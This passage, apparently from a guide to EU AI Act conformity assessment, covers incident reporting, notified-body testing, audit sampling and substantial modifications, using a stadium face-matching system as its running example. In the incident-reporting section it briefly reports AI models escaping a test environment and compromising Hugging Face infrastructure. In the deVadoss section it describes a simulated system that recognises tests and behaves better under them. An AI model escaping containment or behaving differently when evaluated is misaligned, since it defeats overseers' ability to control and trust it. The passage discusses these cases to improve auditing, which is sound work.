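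### One false match, with dates

The following incident is invented. It takes place in March 2028, when the duties for Annex III systems apply. The provider handles it well.

1. **Saturday 4 March.** The software matches a visitor to a banned person. Two stewards confirm the match and hold the visitor in a side room, where he falls in a struggle. The police establish that he is someone else, and he leaves with a sore wrist.
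2. **Monday 6 March.** The visitor complains to the stadium by email. His wrist was broken, and a hospital operated on it on Sunday. The stadium's operator now knows about both the false match and the injury.
3. **Thursday 9 March.** The operator forwards the complaint to the provider's support desk. It should have informed the provider immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours.
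4. **Friday 10 March.** A support employee notices that the complaint mentions an injury and calls the incident officer. The officer has the developers save the logs and a copy of the software version.
5. **Monday 13 March.** The developers run the image through the copy and get the same false match. The picture was dark, and the similarity score was just above the threshold. The stewards would not have stopped the visitor without the alert, so the officer considers a causal link reasonably likely and sends an initial report the same day.
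6. **Thursday 16 March.** After informing the authority, the provider raises the threshold for dark images and warns its other customers. It also searches the logs of all stadiums for similar matches.
7. **Friday 31 March.** The provider sends the complete report, with a risk assessment and the results of the search.

The provider might have argued that the struggle, not the software, caused the injury. The draft guidance does exclude harm from unexpected errors by users. But stewards are supposed to stop people after an alert, and it is foreseeable that someone who has done nothing wrong will resist.

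Article 73 does not explain how to count the days. Under the EU's general rules on time limits, in Regulation 1182/71, the day of the event does not count but weekends do. The deadline is therefore Friday 24 March if the period began when the provider became aware of the incident, and Tuesday 21 March if it began when the stadium did. The report of 13 March meets both deadlines.

Now suppose that another provider has a written procedure under which "the incident officer reports every serious incident within 15 days". It could still miss the limit in several ways:

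| What happens | Date of the report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure counts from when the provider hears of the incident, but the authority counts from when the stadium does | 23 March | Late on the stricter reading |
| The officer counts working days | 30 March | Late |
| The support desk files the complaint under "accuracy", and the officer first sees it at a monthly review on 27 March | 11 April, 15 days after the review | Late |
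| The developers want to prove the cause before anyone reports | After the proof, perhaps in May | Late |

An auditor who checked only the document would find none of these faults. The auditor could find the third by sending the support desk a simulated complaint, and the others by asking the officer to work out the deadline for an invented case.

If the visitor had not broken his wrist, the result would be less certain, because the provider would have to decide whether an hour's wrongful detention infringed an obligation that protects fundamental rights, such as the rule in data protection law that personal data must be accurate. Under the draft guidance, a single detention would probably not require a report. But the draft's examples of reportable incidents include a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. The search in step 6 could therefore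 show that an apparently isolated complaint is part of a serious incident, so the auditor should check that the procedure requires this search after every wrongful detention.

### Why zero reports can mean two things

After its system's first year on the market, the provider may tell its auditor that it has reported no serious incidents. The system may be safe, or the provider may not be finding or reporting the incidents that occur.

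Experience with compulsory incident reporting for AI is limited. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI systems by July 2025. Medicine's longer record suggests that under-reporting can be severe. *Medical Devices*, a 1986 report by the US General Accounting Office, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the federal regulator. For medicines, Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. Neither figure can be transferred directly to the AI Act, because the first is old and the second mostly reflects reporting by doctors rather than manufacturers. But both concern harms that trained staff could see, whereas many people harmed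 by an AI system do not know that one was involved.

A count of zero reports can be weak evidence that no serious incidents occurred. Suppose that ten stadiums each use the face-matching system for 20 games a year, and that stewards confront 40 innocent visitors at every game, or 8,000 a year in total. If one in 1,000 confrontations ends in a serious injury, there will be about eight serious incidents a year. If only 6% of them are reported, as with the medicines, the authority can expect about 0.5 reports a year, and there is a 62% chance that it receives none.

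Compare this with a much safer system, where one confrontation in 20,000 ends in a serious injury and the provider reports every case. The authority can expect 0.4 reports a year, and the chance of none is 67%. A year without reports is almost as likely for the dangerous system as for the safe one. (Both figures assume that incidents occur independently of each other.)

Some incidents also go uncounted because no rule requires anyone to report them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) discusses this problem for general-purpose models, which have a separate reporting duty. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The article concludes that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. For high-risk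 systems, the draft's large-scale threshold could also leave some incidents unreported.

An auditor can check a count of zero serious incidents against records the provider does not control. The stadiums' first-aid logs list visitors treated after an encounter with stewards, and their insurers have records of any claims. If these records contain six broken bones and the provider has reported nothing, the procedure has failed. If they contain none, and the provider has investigated and documented dozens of lesser complaints, the count of zero is much more credible.

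A rise in reports of serious incidents does not necessarily mean that a system has become less safe. A provider that trains its support staff to recognise these incidents may go from no reports to five in a year, even though its system is as safe as before. An auditor who treated the five reports as a failure would give the provider a reason to stop looking for incidents.

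## Examining the technical documentation and testing the system

The provider of the stadium system may have sound procedures for development, risks and incidents and still sell software that mistakes one visitor for another. The notified body therefore also examines the system itself, under point 4 of Annex VII. The provider applies separately for this examination and includes the system's technical documentation in the application.

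The CV tool's provider examines its own technical documentation under internal control, so it doesn't have to give a notified body access to its data or model. It still faces the same questions about what a test result proves.

### What the notified body can examine

Point 4, in the European Commission's text, lets the notified body go deeper into the system step by step:

| Evidence | When the notified body can use it |
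|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Always |
| Training, validation and testing data | Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires |
| Further evidence or tests from the provider | When it needs them for a proper assessment |
| Its own tests | When the provider's tests do not satisfy it |
| The trained model and its parameters | When all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and on a reasoned request |

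The technical documentation must contain everything listed in Annex IV. For testing, the European Commission's text of that annex requires the procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, and any potentially discriminatory impacts. It also requires the test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider whose system failed four tests and passed the fifth must therefore include all five reports.

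Many files will probably fall short of this at first. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers often regard documenting their data as time-consuming and optional, and that auditors lack standard measures of data quality. Small and mid-sized providers may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up. Notified bodies must accept this shorter form, but they can still ask for the evidence behind it.

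The provider can give remote access to the data, so the photographs need not leave its servers. An auditor might look for people who appear in both the training and the test data, because software usually does better on faces it was trained on.

Access may be harder if the provider has labelled photographs by ethnicity to look for bias. Under Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, a provider that processes such sensitive data to correct bias may not let other parties access them. It must also delete them once the bias is corrected. The article does not specify how these rules fit with the notified body's right to full access. The provider could run the comparison itself while the auditor watches. But if it has already deleted the labels, the auditor will have only the old test reports.

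The notified body may ask the provider to run more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's testing, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". Otherwise it doesn't have to run any, so a certificate can rest entirely on tests that the provider designed and carried out.

To test the stadium software, an auditor only has to feed in images and record the alerts. The auditor might need the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, if nobody could explain the test results. Even then, trade secret and intellectual property laws limit access to them.

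A provider that bought its face-recognition model from another company may not have the model's parameters. The amended Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. An auditor should ask for this agreement early, because negotiating one halfway through an assessment is difficult.

### The certificate, refusal and retraining

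If the system conforms to Section 2, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate identifies the provider and the system, gives the conclusions of the examination and states any conditions for its validity. The certificate and its annexes must contain the information needed to evaluate the system's conformity and, where applicable, to control it in use.

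Annex VII does not expressly require the certificate to give an error rate. A useful certificate for the stadium system would still include one. It would also state the software version, the similarity score that triggers an alert, the size of the ban list and the lighting in which the provider tested the system, because the test result may not hold under other conditions.

If the system does not conform, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. A system that fails on human oversight does not conform, even if its accuracy results are good.

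A stricter rule applies if the training data do not meet the Act's requirement. The provider must then retrain the system before applying for a new assessment, and the auditor must explain in its refusal what was wrong with the data. Suppose the developers trained the stadium software almost entirely on photographs of young men. The provider would have to obtain better data and train the model again, which could take months. Warning stadiums that the software is less reliable for older women would not be enough.

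The retraining rule refers only to data "used to train" the system. If the training data were good but the test photographs were unsuitable, the provider needs a new test but does not have to retrain the model. The rule also applies to AI in products under Section A of Annex I.

After certification, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

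### Where the pass mark comes from

Because Section 2 contains no error rates, the notified body mostly has to use the metrics and thresholds the provider fixed before testing. A metric is what the test measures, such as the share of innocent visitors the software flags, and a threshold is the limit the result has to meet. Article 9(8), in the European Commission's current text, requires both to be appropriate to the system's intended purpose.

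Whether a system passes therefore depends partly on the procedure the company used to set its limits. Suppose two companies sell equally good software, which flags one innocent visitor in 1,500. If one company set its limit for such errors at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 2,000, only the first company's software passes. Readers can learn very little from a report that the system "met all acceptance criteria" unless they also know the criteria and the reasons for them.

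*Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, treats the suitability of accuracy thresholds as a question that requires an assessment of the context rather than a yes-or-no answer. The notified body can reject a lenient threshold on the same grounds it would use to reject a risk the provider has accepted, for example because comparable products wrongly flag only one visitor in 5,000.

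The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics it used, in the instructions for use. This gives the auditor a second figure to check, which should match the test report for the version on sale. *Recital 74*, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, also urges providers to communicate the accuracy without misleading statements. The stadium software might correctly be described as "99.9% accurate", but a stadium operator could easily read that as a promise that false alerts will be rare.

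Besides accuracy, Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, such as a dirty lens, and to resist attempts to manipulate it, such as a pattern on a scarf designed to confuse the software. Under the amendment, a system that fulfils the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

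### The choices behind an accuracy figure

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy under the Act is not a purely technical property. It gives the example of an app said to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program always answering "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population.

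If 20 of a stadium's 40,000 visitors are banned, software meant to detect them would classify 99.95% of visitors correctly even if it never raised an alert. It would also pass any test that counts only false matches.

The paper identifies four choices that determine whether a system appears accurate enough. The first is the metric. If the software finds 17 of the 20 banned visitors and wrongly flags 40 others, it has classified 99.9% of all visitors correctly and found 85% of the banned ones, but only 30% of its alerts are right. Choosing between these metrics means deciding how bad it is to confront an innocent person compared with letting a banned one in.

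A provider that uses several metrics must also decide how to balance them. It can combine them into a single score, which is easy to compare with a limit. But that score may improve because the software finds more banned people, even though it also flags more innocent ones. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider separate figures more transparent, although the provider then needs a limit for each.

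The next step is to choose test data, which should resemble the people and conditions the system will encounter. Developers often make sure that a test set has the right proportion of each sex, age group and ethnicity. But a small set of photographs may have all these proportions right and still include very few older black women. The software could then perform badly for these women without anyone noticing.

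Finally, the provider has to choose the acceptance threshold. It might compare the software with a person doing the same job, but must then decide whether to use an average steward or the best one as the benchmark. The threshold also depends on the system's role. In the paper's example, an app that replaces dermatologists' check-ups has to outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner may not need to be as accurate.

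Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming standard on accuracy to leave these choices largely to providers. European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements, and researchers do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. The Act does require providers to justify their metrics in the technical documentation and to give the accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend the system to be used.

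The argument is convincing about the choice of metric, data and limit. But once the provider has fixed these, anyone with access can repeat the test and see whether the software meets the limit.

### What a test with no errors proves

Suppose the stadium system's provider has set a false-match limit of 1 in 1,000 and requires 95% confidence that the system meets it. The provider recruits 3,000 volunteers who are not on the ban list and films each of them once in the stands. The software searches the list for their faces and raises no alerts.

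If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of getting through *n* independent trials without a false match would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 2,995 trials, so 3,000 are just enough. More generally, after *n* trials without an error, the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

The confidence level describes how reliable the method is. Software at or above the limit would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The confidence level does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of being good enough.

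The calculation also requires the trials to be independent, so an auditor should count people rather than images. Ten pictures of each of 300 people are not 3,000 independent trials, because a person who resembles someone on the list may be flagged in all ten.

If one false match occurs in 3,000 trials, the provider can rule out only rates above about 1 in 630, and would need around 4,750 trials to support its original limit. Good software can easily fail a test that allows no errors. If its true false match rate is 1 in 3,000, it has a 63% chance of at least one false match among 3,000 people. Providers with good software therefore have a reason to plan larger tests that allow a few errors.

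They also have a reason to repeat a small test until the software passes. Software with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing each time, but after 14 attempts the chance of at least one pass is about 50%. The auditor therefore needs all the test reports, because a report of one pass can be accurate and still be weak evidence if the failed attempts are left out.

Of the 3,000 volunteers, 300 have dark skin. The software made no errors with them either, but 300 trials can rule out only error rates above about 1 in 100.

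If 4,000 of the 40,000 visitors in a full stadium have dark skin and the software wrongly flags one in 100 of them, it produces 40 false alerts per game. If it wrongly flagged no one else, its overall rate of false alerts would be about 1 in 1,000, the same as before, but every innocent person the stewards confronted would have dark skin.

An auditor should conclude that the test supports the claim that the software meets the limit for the crowd as a whole, under the conditions tested. The test is too small to show whether the software meets the same limit for visitors with dark skin, so the auditor should not write that it treats them the same as other visitors or that it discriminates against them.

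The auditor can ask the provider to test about 2,700 more people with dark skin. If the provider instead recruited more volunteers in the same proportions as before, it would need about 30,000 in total. The Act does not set a minimum sample or require the same limit for every group, so the provider could argue for a smaller test, but it would have to explain why a weaker guarantee is acceptable for these visitors in particular. If the evidence remains too weak to show conformity, the notified body should not issue the certificate.

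Checklists do not settle whether a provider has tested enough people. Buscemi and colleagues propose checking, among other things, whether the provider applies fairness metrics across protected groups, but that check sets no minimum group size. The provider in this example would pass it with either 300 volunteers or 30.

The test with the 3,000 volunteers also does not measure how often the software misses banned visitors. To measure this, the provider needs a second test with people whose photographs it has put on the list. If the software finds 170 of 200 such people, the provider can claim with 95% confidence that it finds at least about 80% of listed people under the test conditions.

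### From the test to the stadium

Testing the software measures how many alerts it produces, but the stewards determine how visitors are treated. Suppose the software has the same test result in two stadiums, with 40 false alerts at a game in each. In one stadium, the stewards compare the pictures carefully, reject 30 of the alerts and confront 10 innocent people. In the other, they confirm every alert and confront all 40.

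The deployer can also change the conditions under which the provider tested the system. If the provider tested the software with 500 people on the ban list and a stadium uses a list of 5,000, the software compares each visitor with ten times as many people, so the rate of false matches could rise almost tenfold without any change to the software. A stadium that lowers the similarity score required for an alert before an important game will also get more false alerts than the provider found in testing.

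A correct result is harder to define for the CV tool. Testers of the stadium software know who each volunteer is, but testers of the CV tool usually have only recruiters' opinions of the applications to compare its results with. A tool that has learned the recruiters' prejudices can therefore score very well.

Providers can narrow this gap before the sale. Article 9 lets them test in real-world conditions under the rules in Article 60, alone or with a future deployer. A trial at a few games would show how often stewards reject a false alert, which a test with photographs cannot measure. But it would cover only those stadiums and those stewards, who may be more careful while someone is watching.

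### Conformity as a rate with an expiry date

The main result of an assessment under Annex VII is a finding that the system does or does not conform. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes replacing this with a claim about how often the system fails. The claim would specify the exact version and settings of the system, the mix of situations in which people use it, a maximum failure rate, a confidence level, an expiry date and what happens when the claim lapses.

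For the stadium system, the claim might be that, with 95% confidence, version 4.2 flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 innocent visitors. The claim would cover afternoon and evening games with up to 500 people on the ban list, and would be valid until June 2029. If the provider changed the software, or monitoring showed that errors had increased, the claim would end early and the stewards would go back to checking photographs by hand.

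The paper criticises the AI Act for not specifying how confident anyone should be in a finding of conformity, or how long the finding holds. The criticism about duration is too broad, because Article 44 limits certificates for Annex III systems to four years. It does apply to internal control, which produces no certificate. The CV tool's provider must keep its declaration of conformity up to date, but the declaration has no end date.

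Notified bodies could adopt much of the proposal without a change in the law. Article 9 already refers to probabilistic thresholds, and a certificate must contain conclusions and can contain conditions. A notified body could therefore use the certificate to state the error rate, the confidence level and the conditions under which the system was tested. A stadium operator would learn far more from this information than from the CE marking.

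A stated rate can still mislead if the company influences how the auditor measures it. deVadoss simulated two ways of doing this:

- **Choosing easy situations.** A company could declare that its system will mostly face conditions in which it does well. In simulated cases where the true failure rate was above the limit, companies that did this obtained approval 46% of the time. With a sufficiently large penalty for declarations that differed from actual use, this fell to 0.2%.
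- **Behaving better in tests.** One simulated system failed 6% of the time in use, against a limit of 5%, but recognised every test and then made 60% fewer errors. It passed 74% of the time. When the auditor instead secretly selected cases from actual use, it passed 0.2% of the time.

The simulations used no real AI system. They show how large these effects can be under the paper's assumptions, but not how often real companies or systems behave this way. The proposal also does not set an acceptable failure rate, so somebody would still have to choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5,000.

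Selecting cases from actual use also requires someone to check afterwards whether the system was right. Stadium stewards can do this for false alerts by finding out who the person is. Banned visitors whom the software missed are much harder to identify, because they walked in without anyone noticing. Claims about these misses would probably still have to rest on tests with volunteers.

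## Repeat audits: were the procedures carried out?

A company's procedures can fall out of use after it passes its first audit. Experienced staff leave, deadlines get tighter, and reviewers start to sign off without doing the checks that used to take them a day. Point 5 of Annex VII therefore requires the notified body to carry out periodic audits to make sure that the provider "maintains and applies" its quality management system, and to give the provider an audit report. Auditors call these repeat visits surveillance audits.

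The stadium system's provider would fail to maintain its quality management system if its test procedure still described software that it replaced a year ago. Even with an up-to-date procedure, the provider would fail to apply the quality management system if developers skipped the procedure before an important game.

During a surveillance audit, the notified body may run additional tests on the AI systems it has certified, but it doesn't have to. The stadium software could therefore go through several of these audits without any outsider testing it again.

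### How often auditors return

The AI Act sets no interval for surveillance audits, so claims that it requires them every 12 months are wrong. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, point 5 still requires only "periodic" audits.

The yearly schedule comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires certification bodies to carry out a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, except in years with a recertification audit. The first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, according to the clause quoted by the IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies. Certifiers may be stricter than this but not more lenient, as European Accreditation's *Question 37.12 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* (2019) explains. If an unforeseen event delays an audit from December to January, the certifier must document the reason and still carry out the audit planned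 for the new year.

Similarly, the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices at least once every 12 months.

Notified bodies will probably audit providers yearly under the AI Act too, because many already do yearly audits. For the stadium system, however, the interval will depend on the notified body's own rules and its contract with the provider. For AI in a medical device, device law requires yearly audits.

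In December 2025, the Commission proposed relaxing that rule so that device manufacturers with good earlier results and no worrying data from the market would be audited only every 24 months. The proposal is not yet law, but Parliament's public health committee has largely kept it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

The notified bodies want stricter conditions. *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026), from their European association, Team-NB, would start every manufacturer at the closest level of surveillance. A manufacturer could move to a medium level after three years without a serious incident, a major non-conformity or another listed problem, and to a reduced level after six. A new problem could send it back immediately. Team-NB's members earn money from audits, so they have an interest in frequent ones. But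 a good record is also a weaker reason to relax surveillance when a product changes every month, because much of the record concerns versions nobody uses any more.

### How long a certificate lasts

*Article 44* of the AI Act limits certificates to four years for AI systems under Annex III and five years for those under Annex I. The provider can repeatedly ask for extensions of up to the same length, but the notified body must re-assess the system each time. A certificate issued for the stadium system in December 2027 would expire by December 2031. With yearly visits, the provider would have three surveillance audits and then a re-assessment.

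ISO certificates usually have a shorter cycle. BIS's *Surveillance* (2020), a page from India's national standards body, describes a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and recertification in the third.

A re-assessment under the Act covers more than a surveillance audit, because the notified body has to decide again whether the system meets the requirements in Section 2. For example, a false match rate that was acceptable in 2027 may be too high in 2031.

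The Act is less clear about whether the quality management system approval also expires. Article 44 limits the validity of "certificates", and Annex VII uses that word only for the certificate on the technical documentation. Article 45 lists quality management system approvals separately from certificates. On a literal reading, the approval has no maximum length, and only the surveillance audits keep it under review. A notified body can avoid the problem by giving the approval and the certificate the same end date.

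### Unannounced audits

A manufacturer that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. The Medical Device Regulation therefore requires at least one unannounced audit every five years, at a random time. The notified body must plan these audits but may not disclose the plan to the manufacturer. The notified body must also test a sample of the devices from production or the market.

Unannounced audits are meant to show how a company works on an ordinary day. Team-NB (2015) quotes earlier guidance that recommended such visits to verify "day-to-day compliance with legal obligations", and BSI's *Unannounced Audits Under MDR and IVDR* gives much the same reason. In Sweden, RISE's *Surveillance and post-certification monitoring activities* states that RISE will carry out at least one unannounced audit during each certificate's five-year term.

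The AI Act has no such rule. Point 5 gives the notified body access to the provider's premises, but does not specify whether the body must announce its visits. A notified body that wants to arrive unannounced should include the right to do so in the contract.

A surprise visit to a software company's office may reveal little, because many developers work from home. An auditor would learn more by checking, without warning the provider, whether the software a stadium is running that day matches the certified version. The stadium's operator would have to agree, since point 5 covers only the provider's premises.

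The Medical Device Regulation also generally bars one person from leading the audits of the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. Annex VII of the AI Act has no equivalent. An auditor who returns every year knows the company well and may notice changes sooner, but may also stop questioning explanations that a newcomer would find strange.

### An audit in the second year

At the first audit, the provider had few records of the procedures that start after the sale. By the second year, it should have hundreds. Suppose the auditors return to the stadium system's provider in December 2029 to examine the past 12 months. They could proceed as follows:

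1. **Pick procedures by name.** The auditors choose particular procedures, such as "review of software changes before release". They give priority to those whose failure could harm visitors and those that caused problems at the last audit.
2. **List the occasions.** For each procedure, they list every time in the past year when staff should have used it.
3. **Take a sample.** They select some of these occasions themselves and ask for the records.
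4. **Compare the records with logs.** They check whether the dates and results match the data that computers recorded automatically.
5. **Talk to the people involved.** They ask the employee named in a record to explain what happened.

The second step is easy to leave out, but the auditors can find missing reviews only if they know how many there should have been. As at the first audit, they should use sources that the people responsible for the procedure don't control:

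| Procedure | When staff should use it | Occasions in the year | Where the auditor finds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of software changes | Before every release | 120 | Release history |
| Check of false alerts | After every game in ten stadiums | 200 | Published fixture lists |
| Decision on whether a complaint is a serious incident | After every complaint about a confrontation | 35 | Support inbox |
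| Risk review | Every three months and after every new installation | 6 | Calendar and sales contracts |

The fourth step can show that a seemingly perfect record is false. Suppose the record for release 87 shows a reviewer's approval at 10:00 on Monday 14 May, after a test with 3,000 images. The release history shows that the stadiums received the new version at 9:12 that morning. The server that runs the tests has no record of a test that day or in the week before.

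The auditors should ask for an explanation before they draw a conclusion. If the release history uses Coordinated Universal Time, its 9:12 is 11:12 in most of the EU in summer, so the approval came first, but the missing test is harder to explain.

Some of this evidence may be gone by the time of a yearly audit. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that the AI system generates for at least six months, if they control them. The provider could delete January's logs before a December audit, unless other rules require it to keep them. The notified body should agree with the provider beforehand on which logs it will need, within the limits that data protection law sets on storing data about visitors.

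Every surveillance audit under ISO/IEC 17021-1 must cover the organisation's operations as well as its documents and records. European Accreditation's *Question 44.2 ISO 17021-1 clause 9.1* (2022) therefore rules out schemes in which the first surveillance audit covers only documents and records, such as schemes for lift maintenance. At the stadium system's provider, the auditors would watch a developer take a change through the review.

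### How many records to check

Suppose developers skipped the required review for 12 of the 120 changes, and the auditors pick ten changes at random. The first change they pick has a 108 in 120 chance of being one that somebody reviewed. If it is, the chance for the second is 107 in 119, and so on. The probability that all ten are reviewed changes is:

(108/120) × (107/119) × … × (99/111) ≈ 0.33

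The auditors would therefore miss the problem completely about a third of the time. With a sample of 25, this falls to about 5%. Rarer failures are harder to find:

| Skipped reviews among 120 changes | Chance that a sample of 10 finds none | Chance that a sample of 25 finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 33% | 5% |
| 6 | 59% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 49% |

If developers skipped only three reviews, the auditors would have to check 76 of the 120 changes to have at least a 95% chance of finding one of the three. If all 25 changes in the sample have a review, the auditors can rule out, with 95% confidence, that developers skipped 13 or more, but developers may still have skipped 12, or one in ten.

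The calculation assumes that the auditors choose records at random. They can often do better by looking where failures are likely. Suppose 30 of the changes were urgent fixes, including all 12 that skipped review. A random sample of ten urgent fixes would miss all 12 in only about one audit in 700. But if only routine changes had skipped review, the same sample would find nothing, so it is sensible to take some records from each group.

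For simple questions, the auditors may not need a sample. A computer can compare the complete release history and list of reviews and show within seconds that 12 reviews are missing. The auditors can then spend their time on what a computer cannot check, such as whether the other 108 reviews were any good.

If a sample contains a skipped review, the auditors still don't know how many reviews the provider skipped in total. They should check more changes or have the provider check all 120, because one forgotten review needs a different remedy from a habit of skipping them.

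### Signs that the records are not genuine

Staff who neglected a procedure all year may try to create the missing records before the auditors arrive. One warning sign is a group of records dated throughout the year whose files were created in the last week of November. This can be innocent, since moving documents to a new system may reset their creation dates. The auditors can look for evidence outside the file, such as an email from March that mentions a review recorded for that month.

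Identical risk reviews are another warning sign. The provider may have held every review on time and reached the same conclusion in the same words. That is plausible if nothing changed, but not if the provider supplied two new stadiums that year and started to support a different camera. The auditors should list such events first and then look for them in the reviews.

Auditors should also look at corrective actions that the provider closed without checking whether they worked. Suppose monitoring showed that stewards at one stadium confirmed almost every alert without looking, and the provider held a training session and closed the case the same day. The record shows that the training took place, but the provider should also have compared the share of rejected alerts before and after it. Team-NB's proposal for medical devices lists several reasons for closer surveillance, including a lack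 of evidence that corrective actions are effective. Another reason is credible information from outsiders or from people who learned of a problem at work. An employee may know about backdated records that no sample would reveal.

None of these signs proves that anyone falsified a record, but each justifies a larger sample.

### Changes between audits

The provider can change its software between audits, but point 4.7 of Annex VII requires it to report changes that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. If the notified body approves such a change through a supplement to the certificate, the supplement is valid only as long as the certificate is.

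A substantial modification, as Article 3(23) defines it, needs a new assessment: an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For the stadium system, the rules might work like this:

| Change | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| A new layout for the page with customers' invoices | No report, because the change cannot affect compliance or the intended purpose |
| Support for a new type of camera | A report to the notified body and, if the results are good, a supplement |
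| Retraining within limits that the provider set out at the initial assessment | No new assessment |
| A new function that searches the crowd for missing children | A new assessment, because the intended purpose changes |

Providers can therefore avoid many new assessments by planning ahead. Article 43(4) exempts planned changes only for systems that "continue to learn" after the sale, and it is debatable whether this includes software that developers retrain in-house and then release as a new version. But the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) excludes changes to any kind of system that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment.

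The plan must be specific to work as a safeguard. A notified body should not accept "We will retrain the model to improve its performance", because that would cover almost any change. A better plan for the stadium system would allow monthly retraining with new images from the same types of camera, require a test on a fixed set of volunteers before each release, and prohibit the release of any version with a false match rate above 1 in 1,000. At a surveillance audit, the auditors could then check every release against the plan. They should also compare the latest version with the one the notified body originally certified.

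It is unclear whether the provider must still report planned changes under point 4.7. Article 43(4) establishes only that these changes are not substantial modifications, while point 4.7 covers "any change" that could affect compliance. The provider and the notified body should settle this in writing at the start.

### Systems that change every few days

A yearly audit suits a product that changes once or twice a year, but the stadium software changes 120 times, or about every three days. Suppose an update in January doubles the number of false alerts for older visitors, and one in October happens to correct the fault. Auditors who test only the current version in December will miss the fault, although stewards confronted too many older visitors for nine months. To find it, they would have to test older versions or examine the whole year's monitoring data.

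Reviewing each change before release would detect such faults earlier, but it takes time. For medical devices, new EU rules will give notified bodies up to 30 days to review a planned change, 90 days for any further assessment and 20 days to issue a supplement from February 2027, according to *EU Implements New Rules On Uniform Procedural Requirements For Notified Body Assessments* (Roy, 2026). If each step took the maximum, the supplement for a change reported on 1 March would be issued on 19 July at the earliest. The AI Act sets no time limits for these decisions. Slow decisions give a provider a reason to postpone useful fixes, or to convince itself that a change is too small to report.

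Providers and auditors may also disagree about whether a system has changed substantially. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes an AI system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds new fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its results. Hospital engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists the system is still the same. Many doctors disagree and want a full re-assessment.

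Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if its function, the requirements that define when it works properly, and how well it meets them all stay the same. The new fairness constraints and explanations change the requirements, so the hospital has a different system unless the provider planned these changes in advance. These criteria give auditors a clearer basis for comparison than a single accuracy figure. As a legal test, they would be stricter than the Act, because even an improvement in accuracy would produce a new system.

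The example also shows a limit of auditing only the provider. The provider's release history would not contain the changes that the hospital's engineers made, or a stadium's changes to the similarity score for alerts, so the auditors also need data from the deployers.

### What replaces repeat audits under internal control

The CV tool's provider uses internal control, so no outside auditor returns to check whether it still follows its procedures. The provider must check this itself through its quality management system and its monitoring of the tool in use.

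The rules on substantial modification also apply to the CV tool, but the provider alone decides whether a change qualifies, with no notified body to review the decision. The provider has to repeat the internal control procedure after a substantial modification, so it has an incentive to call a change minor. Its decisions would be more credible if someone who did not develop the change gave a written reason for each one.

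The provider could also use the audit method described above. An employee from another department can list the year's releases, take a random sample and compare the reviews with the logs. This costs little and would find many of the same gaps, as long as the employee can report bad news without fear for their job.

Some providers will pay for outside checks. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 normally gets a yearly visit from its certifier, and a large employer might insist on a right to audit the CV tool before signing a contract. Neither check replaces internal control.

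The Commission could also use its power under Article 43(6) to make outside audits compulsory. It could, for example, require a notified body to approve and regularly audit the quality management system of a company that sells hiring tools, while letting the company examine each tool itself.

Until then, the only compulsory outside check on the CV tool is an inspection by a market surveillance authority, which has no fixed date. The provider must keep its declaration of conformity available for ten years after the tool goes on the market. An authority that receives a complaint in 2033 could therefore ask why the provider treated an update in 2029 as minor. If nobody wrote down the reason at the time, the provider would have to reconstruct it from memory.

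## What a finding of non-conformity does to market access

Suppose the auditors at the stadium system's provider find that developers skipped 12 of the year's 120 reviews. That is a non-conformity, but the auditors cannot take the software off the market because of it. What happens next depends on who makes the finding:

| Who makes the finding | What can follow | Main articles |
|---|---|---|
| The notified body | It refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate or approval | 44 and 45 |
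| The provider | It corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls its own system | 20 |
| A market surveillance authority | It orders corrections, restricts or bans sales, or has the system recalled | 79 to 83 |

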